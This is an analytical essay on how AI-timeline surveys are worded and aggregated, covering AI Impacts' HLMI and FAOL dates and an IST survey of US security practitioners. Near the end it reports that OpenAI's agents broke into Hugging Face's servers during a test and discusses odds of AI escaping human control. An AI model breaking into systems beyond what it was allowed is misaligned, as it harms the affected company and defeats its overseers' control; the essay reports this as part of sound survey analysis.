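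The survey's other answers give some support to the idea that people asked about "every task" do not go through the hardest tasks one by one. Respondents thought it would take 27 years before AI could solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, three years longer than they gave HLMI. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine could be better than every mathematician without solving a problem that none of them has solved. Each task question also went to only about 250 people.

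Another suggestion is that "occupations" makes people think of physical work and "tasks" does not. The researchers base this on their experience of testing the survey with people who thought aloud as they took it. The jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automatable are evidence against this. Computing and mathematics came top with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, who include surgeons, came third with 56, ahead of management with 49 and the arts, media and sport with 39. If respondents had mainly doubted that robots could do manual work, one would expect more of them to have named electricians and plumbers.

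Finally, people may have taken FAOL to mean that machines had actually replaced workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. This would be an easy mistake, since "automation" in ordinary speech means an actual change in a workplace. The evidence is again the researchers' impression from testing.

Respondents also estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same average speed, the median projection was that the area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. But HLMI requires human-level performance in every area, including the slowest, so the projection only weakly supports the earlier date.

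Attention to the hardest cases seems the most convincing of these explanations, but the survey data can't separate it from the others. Until someone can tell them apart, 2047 and 2116 are both accurate answers to the question of when AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything. The date depends on how the question is worded, so anyone who quotes only one is also choosing a wording.

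### How the dates have moved since 2016

Repeating a survey with the same wording partly avoids this problem, because any bias the wording introduces may stay roughly the same. A change in the answers is then more likely to reflect a change in opinion. AI Impacts' own record, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

| Survey | Respondents | 50 percent chance of HLMI | 50 percent chance of FAOL | Gap |
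|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts first published that year, then changed it to 2060 after small improvements to its code and data cleaning.)

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that second period. The shift was too large to be due to chance. It also wasn't caused by surveying authors from six publication venues instead of two, because authors from the original two gave very similar answers to the full sample.

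Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks moved far less than their forecasts for HLMI, which came forward by 13 years, and FAOL, which came forward by 48. The two surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. On average, the expected date for these tasks came forward by one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. Distant dates have more room to move, but the size of the difference also suggests that answers to broad questions partly reflect a general feeling about how AI is going, which can change much faster than people's views on any single problem.

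The newest results are from December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the project's website, describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents. Searches did not find the full paper, so the 2024 dates in the table rest on a press account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies (10 percent), and then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. A Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same survey date and a response rate of about a tenth.

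The response rate was a third lower than in 2023. Portfolio doesn't mention any new comparison with people who declined or report how far apart the two formats were. It does include the researchers' warning that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find respondents. Those employees have seen systems that nobody outside has, so having too few of them matters more for a question about dates than for most questions.

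The results of the 2024 survey came out in September 2026, some 21 months after it was taken. The HLMI date had earlier moved by 13 years in less time than that, so 2042 may be a poor guide to what the same researchers think now. The survey also predates all of the models of 2025 and 2026, so a politician who cites it in late 2026 as what researchers "now expect" is describing out-of-date opinion. The length of task that AI agents can complete, as METR measures it, would grow eightfold in 21 months if it doubled every seven months, and about 38-fold if it doubled every four. The survey is still useful as a fourth point in the series, because it shows that the 2023 drop was not a brief reaction to ChatGPT.

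### Choices when writing a date question

The best format for a new survey depends on the decision it is meant to inform. An official considering a rule that takes effect in 2028 needs the chance that AGI comes before then, so it makes sense to fix the year and ask for a probability. Someone who wants to know how soon trouble could start needs the P10, which requires fixing the probability and asking for a year. If the years are fixed, at least one should be close, because a respondent who expects the event in three years can't show that when the shortest period offered is ten. Using both formats is better still, provided the researchers publish the two results separately as well as the average.

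Asking about particular jobs or tasks before the broad question makes people think about difficult cases, while asking about them afterwards keeps the researchers' choice of examples from influencing the broad answer. Randomizing the order would show how much this matters. AI Impacts could also use random assignment to study the gap between HLMI and FAOL. It could give half of the FAOL respondents the instruction about undisrupted science and, separately, omit the occupation questions for half of them. If the occupation questions caused the gap, the FAOL date would move closer to 2047 in the groups that skipped them, with or without the instruction. However, splitting the 774 people who answered about FAOL in 2023 into four groups would leave fewer than 200 in each, so small differences between the groups would be hard to detect.

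Some respondents think the event may never happen, which is hard to express in the fixed-probabilities format. Someone who sees a 15 percent chance that HLMI is impossible cannot truthfully name a year by which it is 90 percent likely, so they can skip the question or invent a distant date. In the fixed-years format, they can give probabilities that never exceed 85 percent. But even with these answers, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, which always rises to 100 percent eventually, so the analysis leaves out their doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids this by first asking whether AGI will come this century, and only then asking when.

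Letting people say that the event has already happened may now be just as important. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those who answered, 3.9 percent said that AGI can't be achieved and 22.3 percent said that it already exists. A question starting "How many years until" would have left more than a fifth of them without an accurate answer. The survey offered ranges such as "three to five years", which are quick to choose from but don't record how sure each person is.

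The last choice is whether to show respondents any data before they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute does, and its groups gave similar forecasts on a narrow, near-term question, METR's 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026. Their forecasts diverged over longer periods. For the eight-hour threshold, the median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

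The data shown to people can also change their forecasts. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower. Dates may be less sensitive than tiny probabilities, but people would tend to give earlier dates after seeing a chart in which AI's abilities double every four months rather than every seven, and a survey designer could honestly present either chart. A designer who wants informed answers could show the chart to a random half of the respondents, then report the date that group gave and how much it differed from the other group's.

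## Combining individual answers into one forecast

Officials and journalists usually quote a single year from a survey, although each respondent gives a separate set of answers. To get that year, analysts first remove or correct answers that make no sense. They then fit a curve to each respondent's answers, combine the curves and read a date off the result. Respondents don't see these steps, and some of the analysts' choices can move the date by decades.

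### Checking the answers

A respondent's three years should satisfy P10 ≤ P50 ≤ P90. Someone who gives AGI a 10 percent chance by 2040 can't also give it a 50 percent chance by 2035, because the chance that something has already happened can't fall over time. If the three years are in reverse order, the respondent probably mixed up the labels, and the analyst can swap the P10 and P90. Other disordered answers are harder to interpret, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept only the P50 from those.

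In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers that gave lower probabilities for later years, about 3 percent of the 17,793 they checked. They also excluded 117 answers whose three probabilities added up to 100 percent, if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people had probably divided 100 percent among three periods. If someone answers 20, 30 and 50 percent for 10, 20 and 50 years and means them as shares, their chance within 50 years is 100 percent, twice the 50 percent an analyst would record.

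Some corrections to survey answers are guesses, though usually safe ones. When the survey asked for a number of years and someone typed a number between 2000 and 3000, the team assumed it was a calendar year, so "2033" became 10 years. If someone meant 2,500 years, the team would have recorded 477.

### Fitting a curve to each person

One simple curve for a respondent's three answers is the two-piece normal, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at the respondent's P50. Half the probability lies on each side. Write Φ for the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The chance that the event has happened by the end of year t is then:

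F(t) = Φ((t − P50) / s₁) up to P50, where s₁ = (P50 − P10) / 1.28

F(t) = Φ((t − P50) / s₂) after P50, where s₂ = (P90 − P50) / 1.28

The number 1.28 appears because 10 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, and another 10 percent lies more than 1.28 above it. The curve therefore passes through all three answers.

Take three invented respondents:

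- A answers 2027, 2029 and 2033.
- B answers 2028, 2032 and 2045.
- C answers 2035, 2060 and 2110.

For B, s₁ is 4 / 1.28, or about 3.1 years, and s₂ is 13 / 1.28, or about 10.2 years. This makes B's curve lopsided, as it should be, but the probability per year also drops suddenly by more than two-thirds at B's P50, which B presumably doesn't believe. The textbook version of the split normal avoids this drop by putting unequal amounts of probability on the two sides. However, centring that version on B's P50 would give B only a 24 percent chance of AGI by 2032, instead of the 50 percent B stated.

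### From three curves to one date

The simplest summary ignores the curves. If m₁ to mₙ are the respondents' P50s, the median of medians is:

M = median(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ)

For A, B and C this is 2032. The mean of their medians is (2029 + 2032 + 2060) / 3, or about 2040.

A pooled distribution uses each person's whole curve. The usual way to make one is to average everybody's cumulative probability, year by year, with equal weight:

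F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

| By the end of | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 63% | 26% | 6% | 31.6% |
| 2032 | 83% | 50% | 8% | 46.9% |
| 2033 | 90% | 54% | 8% | 50.7% |
| 2040 | 100% | 78% | 15% | 64.6% |
| 2050 | 100% | 96% | 30% | 75.5% |

The average passes 50 percent during 2033, so the pooled median is 2033. The pooled chance of AGI by 2050 is about 75 percent.

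The mean of medians is the latest of the three dates because it depends on how late C's answer is. The median of medians would be the same for any answer from C that is later than B's. The pooled median is nearly as stable, because C's probability in 2033 is 8 percent, and a later forecast from C could lower it only to zero.

C's doubts have a larger effect on the later years. If an analyst took the median of the three probabilities in each year instead of their average, the combined forecast from 2027 onwards would be B's curve, which gives a 96 percent chance of AGI by 2050. That is about 20 points higher than the average, although the two methods put the 50 percent date only a year apart.

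Taking the median probability in each year gives the same forecast as taking the median year at each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't proved it. It holds for an odd number of respondents whose probability curves are continuous and rising. The median probability for 2040 is at least 50 percent exactly when more than half the respondents give at least 50 percent by 2040. That is also exactly when the median year for reaching 50 percent is 2040 or earlier. The same argument works for any other year and probability. With an even number of respondents, the two results can differ slightly because analysts average the two middle values.

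### "Never" and the current year

If C answers "never" to all three questions, the mean of medians no longer exists. The other summaries still exist, but their values depend on whether the analyst keeps C in the data.

| Treatment of C | Median of medians | Pooled median | Pooled chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 2032 | 2033 | 75% |
| "Never", kept as a zero chance in every year | 2032 | 2034 | 65% |
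| "Never", dropped as not being a number | between 2030 and 2031 | 2031 | 98% |

Dropping C makes the group look almost certain of AGI by 2050, even though a third of its members think AGI will never come. With C included, the pooled probability can't rise above 67 percent, so there is no pooled P90, and a report should state this instead of giving a year.

Grace and colleagues kept answers of "never" by converting them to numbers. In 2022 they used the largest number that any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they used 100 million years. The change barely affects a pooled probability for this century, since both numbers imply a probability close to zero, but it makes an ordinary average of years meaningless. According to Adamczewski, the mean answer for a 50 percent chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. About 390 people answered that question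 in years, so three entries of 100 million would be enough to produce such a mean.

The present also sets a limit. A normal curve has no lower end, so it puts some probability on years that have already passed. Suppose a survey closes at the end of 2026 without AGI. About 3 percent of A's and B's curves and 4 percent of C's lie before that date. One remedy is to cut off that part and scale up the rest:

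F*(t) = (F(t) − F(2026)) / (1 − F(2026))

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did something similar, drawing random years from the respondents' curves and redrawing any that fell before 2026. In the example, this delays the pooled median by about six months, into 2034, and lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 by one percentage point. The effect is small because anyone whose P10 is 2026 or later has at most 10 percent of their curve before 2026. But it can shift one person's early dates more. C gave 2035 as the date for a 10 percent chance, and the rescaled curve doesn't reach 10 percent until about 2039. An analyst could keep C's stated dates by moving the 4 percent of C's curve that falls before 2026 to just after the start of that year, but this would attribute to C a belief in almost immediate AGI that C never expressed.

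### How AI Impacts gets its dates

AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution for each respondent, which starts at the date of the survey and so needs no floor. If x is the number of years from the survey, the probability density is proportional to:

x^(k−1) × e^(−x/θ)

The number k sets the curve's shape, and θ stretches or compresses it in time. For each person, a computer looks for the k and θ that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. Grace and colleagues then average the cumulative curves with equal weight, as in the example above. Fitting curves also lets them combine answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, which they could not do with the raw answers.

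A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't match all three of a respondent's answers. If respondent B had answered at the end of 2026, B's P10, P50 and P90 would be 2, 6 and 19 years away. A gamma curve fitted to the first two points reaches 90 percent in about 2040, five years before B's answer of 2045.

Adamczewski shows that the computer often deals with this by matching two points well and nearly ignoring the third, which is always the 10 or 90 percent point. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Measured in squared probability, that gap looks modest. In odds it is enormous, because the respondent's 9 to 1 became about 7,000 to 1. He recommends minimising the log loss instead, which penalises errors near 0 and 100 percent more heavily. If p is the stated probability and q the curve's, the log loss is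 the sum over the three answers of:

−[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

He judges that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15 percent of answers. He also tried other families of curve, including his own proprietary ones, which pass exactly through all three points and are available through a paid service. None of this changed the combined forecast much. He had a commercial reason to find that better curves matter, so his report that they hardly do is fairly convincing. Researchers should still fix the fits before quoting any individual's curve, but gamma distributions don't seem to have produced the 2047 date.

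How the answers are combined matters far more. Adamczewski's preferred forecast takes the median curve and gives equal weight to the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Answers included | Method | 20 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 80 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
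| FAOL | Average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median of exact-fitting curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The headline 50 percent date moves from 2047 to 2073 without anyone changing an answer. Most of those 26 years come from including FAOL, since Adamczewski found that his method gives 50 percent dates very similar to the original ones when he keeps the two questions separate. Using the median mainly makes the forecast look more certain. The combined forecast reaches 80 percent in 2103, seven years before HLMI alone does under the original method, even though it includes the much later FAOL answers. With averaging, a minority who expect the event very late or never can keep the average below 80 percent for centuries, which is why FAOL's 80 percent date is 2843. With the median,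 it doesn't matter how late the minority's answers are.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and moderate confidence about merging the two questions. He argues for merging them because readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do, and they seem to choose the earlier one. Of the first 20 works he found citing the 2024 preprint, six reported only an HLMI date, one reported both HLMI and FAOL dates, and none reported only a FAOL date. He adds that AI Impacts already merges answers from its two formats (fixed years and fixed probabilities), which differ by 17 years, so it can't object to merging on principle.

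That is a good argument against quoting 2047 alone, but a weaker one for quoting 2073. Nobody knows why the two questions get such different answers, so there is no basis for deciding which date deserves more weight, and weighting them equally would be right only by luck. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* nevertheless calls the report's changes improvements. The dates published from the 2024 survey are still separate for HLMI and FAOL.

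Adamczewski's most useful suggestion is to show how much respondents disagree. The shaded band around AI Impacts' published curve is a 95 percent confidence interval for the average, and it gets narrower as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. A band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1 and 60 percent. For full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 or 2100, answers form one large group near zero and another near 100 percent, so an average in the middle describes hardly anyone's opinion.

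### Combining probabilities

Analysts do not need to fit curves to risk estimates, but they still have to choose how to combine the estimates. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 10 and 50 percent.

The mean is (1 + 10 + 50) / 3, or about 20 percent, and the median is 10 percent. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), then takes the nth root of their product:

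O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the combined probability is O / (1 + O)

The odds here are 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. The cube root of their product is 0.104, which is a probability of about 9 percent.

The mean is defensible when each person might be right and there is no way to tell who is. If an official thinks each of the three estimates is equally likely to be correct, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and that is the figure to multiply by the expected damage. The mean also keeps totals consistent. In the earlier example, the mean chances of AGI by 2030, from 2031 to 2050, and later or never add up to 100 percent, while the medians are 26, 37 and 4 percent, which add up to 67. However, one careless or exaggerated high answer can dominate the mean. The 50 percent answer accounts for more than four-fifths of the 20 percent.

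The median suits a claim about what a typical respondent believes. It is also the safest choice when some people may have misread the question. But it discards information, because it would still be 10 percent if the highest answer were 99 percent instead of 50.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense when respondents have thought carefully about very small or very large probabilities. Changing the lowest answer from 1 percent to 0.1 percent hardly affects the arithmetic mean, but it cuts the geometric result from 9 to under 5 percent. That drop is appropriate if the person has good evidence that the risk is one in a thousand, but not if they only meant "very unlikely". The geometric method also has the advantage that if a new fact triples everyone's odds, the combined odds triple too, which isn't generally true of the arithmetic mean.

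The geometric method fails when anyone answers 0 or 100 percent. A single zero makes the combined probability zero, however high the other answers are, and a zero together with a 100 leaves it undefined. Analysts can replace extreme answers with a limit, but then the result depends heavily on the limit chosen. For AI Impacts' timeline data, Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives about the same curve as the geometric method does when every probability below 10 percent is raised to 10 and every one above 90 is lowered to 90. He considers those limits far too severe, since half the respondents were asked for the years at which they would give chances of 10 and 90 percent.

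If a survey publishes all three figures, readers can see when the conclusion depends on how the answers are combined. Here, "one in five" and "one in eleven" would both be honest summaries of the same three answers.

### Weighting people by past accuracy

Equal weighting gives careful and careless forecasters the same influence. In the best-known alternative, the classical model developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the analyst first tests the experts with "seed" questions. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. The experts answer in percentiles, just as they do for the real question.

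Someone whose percentiles mean what they should will see about 10 percent of the true answers fall below their P10, 40 percent between P10 and P50, 40 percent between P50 and P90, and 10 percent above P90. (Cooke's own applications usually use the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, with shares to match.) If N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ these expected shares and sᵢ the shares that actually occur, the analyst calculates:

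D = 2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a D at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts gain nothing by giving extremely wide ones. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The pooled forecast averages the experts' cumulative curves using these weights instead of equal ones.

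Calibration scores can differ widely between experts. Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions, where the ideal result is 2, 8, 8 and 2 answers in the four ranges. One gets 3, 7, 8 and 2, for a calibration score of about 0.90. The other is overconfident and gets 6, 4, 4 and 6, for a score of about 0.0016. With equal information scores, the first expert would count over 500 times as much as the second, so the combined forecast would be almost entirely the first expert's.

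Weighting A, B and C at 60, 30 and 10 percent would move the pooled median from 2033 to 2031, while reversing the weights would move it to 2045. Weighting can therefore change the forecast as much as any choice discussed so far, and it is worth doing only if the seed questions measure the skill that the forecast requires.

The main obstacle to weighting AGI forecasters by accuracy is that AGI has no past cases to use as seed questions. Analysts would have to use questions such as next year's benchmark scores and assume that people who forecast those well also forecast well over decades. They would also need enough questions per person to distinguish skill from luck. The AI Impacts survey covers 39 tasks, many of which could be checked within a decade, but Grace and colleagues showed each respondent only four. A standing panel such as LEAP is better suited to this because its members answer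 several questions a month, many of which resolve within a year or two. Its researchers could publish an accuracy-weighted forecast next to the equal-weight one, which would show whether the panel's best short-term forecasters expect AGI sooner or later than the rest.

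## Surveying national security practitioners

The forecasts discussed so far come mostly from AI researchers and practised forecasters. The people who decide, or advise on, which chips a country may export and how its army uses AI had rarely put numbers on what they expect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected such numbers from 111 people in or close to the US security establishment. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published their report in September 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Two of its four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised on the questions.

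One of those two, Bridget Williams, said at the launch that her institute had found this group very hard to reach in the past. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) compiles her remarks and those of other speakers. The difficulty of reaching this group makes the survey valuable and also explains most of its weaknesses, since IST had to start with people it could reach.

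### Who answered

IST wrote and tested the questionnaire between January and March 2026 and collected answers online from 30 April to 15 July. It found people through its staff's professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 350 people it invited, 111 (32 percent) finished. The survey had over 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 for taking it. Sixteen of the 111 answered in an interview.

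IST's response rate was about twice that of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the two rates aren't comparable. The people who replied to AI Impacts could represent a known group of authors. IST invited people whom it or its participants already knew, so even if all 350 had answered, the results would have described only that circle. People also tend to suggest colleagues who read the same reports and go to the same meetings, so the 111 answers probably contain less independent information than 111 from people who didn't know each other.

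About 87 percent of respondents work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They include former under secretaries and retired generals. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. Only 9 percent, or about nine people, had served in the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports.

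Respondents also know far more about AI than most security officials do. Technology or technology policy was a main area of expertise for 55 percent, ahead of defence at 35 percent, and 85 percent work on AI risks and opportunities as part of their job. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably has too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan are less careful in their foreword, where they present the sample size as a protection against bias in either direction. A larger sample reduces chance error, but it can't correct for bias in who is invited.

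Everyone saw the answer options in the same order. People tend to favour options near the top of a list, so this could have affected the questions that asked them to rank threats or pick priorities, but not the years and probabilities they typed in themselves. Some of the 16 respondents (out of 111) who were interviewed could have given more respectable answers than they would have alone, but 16 people can move a median only slightly.

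### Dates for AGI and superintelligence

The survey defines an "AGI-like" system as a future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and an "ASI-like" system as one that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. It doesn't specify whether "human-level" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field, so a respondent with an average adult in mind could give a much earlier date than one thinking of specialists. The definition also leaves out physical work, cost and whether the system must be on sale, all of which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP) had to consider. The report gives no rule for deciding later whether the event has happened, so nobody will be able to score these forecasts. Some respondents rejected the concepts, and one wrote that AGI and ASI are not useful for informing policy.

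The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a median best guess (P50) of 2032 for AGI-like systems. Of those who answered, 63 percent gave 2032 or earlier and 80 percent gave 2035 or earlier. The median P90 was 2040.

The figure "80 percent by 2035" is the share of respondents whose best guess for AGI is 2035 or earlier, not an 80 percent chance of AGI by then. Each of these respondents has said only that AGI by 2035 is at least as likely as not, so the whole group's average probability could be anywhere from 40 percent to nearly 90 percent. It would be 40 percent if they all put the chance at exactly 50 percent and everyone else put it at zero, and nearly 90 percent if they were all certain and everyone else was just short of 50 percent. The researchers also produced a pooled distribution, which narrows this range, but only by assuming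 a probability curve for each respondent.

Nineteen respondents (17 percent) had trouble with percentiles and gave their three years out of order. Two of them gave the years in exactly reverse order, which the researchers corrected. For the other 17, the researchers used only the P50s. AI Impacts excluded about 3 percent of answers for a similar fault, though the comparison is rough because it counted answers and IST counted people.

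If 17 people misunderstood the format, their P50s are suspect too, but excluding them would not move the headline median past 2032. Assuming all 111 respondents gave a P50, the 63 percent who answered 2032 or earlier are 70 people. Even if all 17 were in that group, removing them would leave 53 of 94 people, or 56 percent, at 2032 or earlier. The figures for early and late arrival are less reliable because they rest on fewer people, probably those more comfortable with numbers.

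For the move from AGI to ASI, the median date was 2038, which the report describes as "a median gap of just five years". Subtracting 2032 from 2038 gives six, but the report hasn't made an arithmetical mistake. The researchers worked out the gap for each respondent and then took the median of those gaps, which need not equal the gap between the two medians. Three invented respondents show how this happens:

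| Respondent | AGI | ASI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
| B | 2032 | 2037 | 5 years |
| C | 2035 | 2040 | 5 years |
| Median | 2032 | 2038 | 5 years |

The median of individual gaps better measures how long people expect the transition from AGI to ASI to take, because it compares each person's ASI date with their own AGI date. However, adding this five-year median gap to the median AGI date of 2032 gives 2037, which is not the group's median date for ASI.

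Twenty respondents said that the transition to ASI would never happen, and they affect the results more than the missing year does. The five-year median must exclude them, because they gave no gap between AGI and ASI. The report also states that 81 percent expect the transition within ten years of AGI, and this figure almost certainly excludes the twenty as well. If all 111 people answered, the twenty are 18 percent of the total, so including them would leave only about 1 percent expecting a gap of more than ten years. If even ten people had skipped the question, the two figures would add up to more than 100 percent. With the twenty excluded, the 81 percent would be about 74 of the remaining 91 people, or two-thirds of all 111.

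The 2038 date may also leave out the twenty respondents who think superintelligence will never follow AGI. The median of the 91 dates given is the 46th in order. Counting the twenty as later than any date would make the median the 56th, which would be a later year unless many people gave the same one. A careful summary is that most respondents expect superintelligence within ten years of AGI, and nearly a fifth think it will never come.

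### Losing control

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. The middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters towards both ends, so few people gave an answer near the median.

The Institute for Security and Technology changed this result in its press release, writing that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". In the report, 33 percent is the median probability that respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expected loss of control. The share who think loss of control more likely than not could be a third, but the reported figures show only that it is between a quarter and a half, because a quarter of answers were at or above 75 percent and half were at or below 33 percent.

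The press release also describes the scenario as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a condition missing from the report's account of the question. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers for a weekend would have operated outside human control, but it wouldn't meet this condition if its owners could still shut it down. If the questionnaire included the condition, respondents were forecasting something much worse than the report describes; otherwise, the press release makes their answers sound more alarming than they were.

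Other answers suggest that many respondents had something milder in mind than a permanent loss of control. Half put the chance of losing control within ten years at 33 percent or more, but only 26 percent put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe before 2050 at 10 percent or more. So at least about a quarter of respondents gave loss of control a chance of 33 percent or more but gave catastrophe less than 10 percent over a longer period, which would be strange if they were all picturing a permanent loss of control.

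The wording at the launch was even further from the survey result. Mauro quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that respondents are "very confident" AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but the median respondent gave this about a one-in-three chance.

The survey offers only limited evidence on whether people could detect or stop such a system. Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, 5 percent were very confident and 39 percent were sceptical. The report's main discussion adds that 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible to restore control over an AI system that exceeded its limits, and that 48 percent thought it depended entirely on how the system was built. The discussion doesn't mention that only the 42 people who chose to answer the cybersecurity section saw that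 question.

These answers may already be out of date. In the press release, Tkeshelashvili says the recent incidents involving loss of control of AI models happened after the survey closed, and thinks they would have influenced the results. In the best known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July, shortly before the survey closed, but Hugging Face did not disclose it until 16 July, so few if any respondents could have known about it.

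### The 61 percent

The survey's most quotable result compares the risk respondents expect with the risk they would accept. The researchers asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Forty percent of respondents put it at 5 percent or more, including the 26 percent who put it at 10 percent or more. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent.

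The researchers also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The most common answer was less than 1 percent, which 35 percent of people chose. Another 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

According to the executive summary, 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above their own limit. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both, half of the sample. The percentages in the report correspond to these numbers of people:

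| Estimated risk, compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to one or both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61 percent is therefore 34 people, or 31 percent of the whole sample. Nobody knows what the other 55 would have said, so the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 31 percent, if all of them had put the risk below their limit, to 80 percent, if none had. Even if the 56 were a random sample of some larger community, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 48 to 74 percent, which includes values below half.

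The comparison also uses ranges rather than exact values. Someone who chose "1 to under 5 percent" for both questions might expect a 1 percent risk and accept a 4 percent risk, yet the researchers would count them as "at or above" their limit. Only 25 people, or 45 percent of those who answered both questions, clearly expected more risk than they would accept.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report the finding correctly where they present it, with the number of respondents and the three-way split, but other parts of the document overstate it. The foreword refers to a majority of respondents and bases this on conversations with over 100 experts. The discussion says most experts believe the risk "right now" exceeds their threshold, although the question covered the years to 2050. The title of an appendix chart says most experts place the risk above their threshold, when 45 percent do.

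The press release from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) opens with "a majority of national security experts" and reports that "61% felt" the risk was at or above their limit. It omits the qualifier "of those who answered both questions", which appears on IST's web page for the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described the result as being about the risk that humans lose control of AI and cause a catastrophe. But the question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, and respondents ranked misuse by people as the highest threat.

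Respondents whose estimate is above their own limit don't necessarily want to slow down. They might expect much of the risk to come from other countries' AI, and think it would be worse if the United States fell behind. When IST asked about the balance between speed and safety, 32 percent leaned towards or strongly prioritised safety, 29 percent preferred speed and 38 percent wanted a balance. The report calls this slightly skewed toward caution, though the difference between the safety and speed groups is three or four people out of 111.

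### What else the practitioners said

Questions about timelines and catastrophe made up a small part of the survey. All respondents answered the general questions, and smaller groups chose to answer sections on particular fields.

| Result | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, is among the top three AI threats to US security | 72% | Everyone |
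| Speed of response is among the main gaps in defending against AI threats | 59% | Everyone |
| Only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% | Everyone |
| AI will raise the risk of escalation between the US and China | 54% | Everyone |
| The US should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons | 61% | Everyone |
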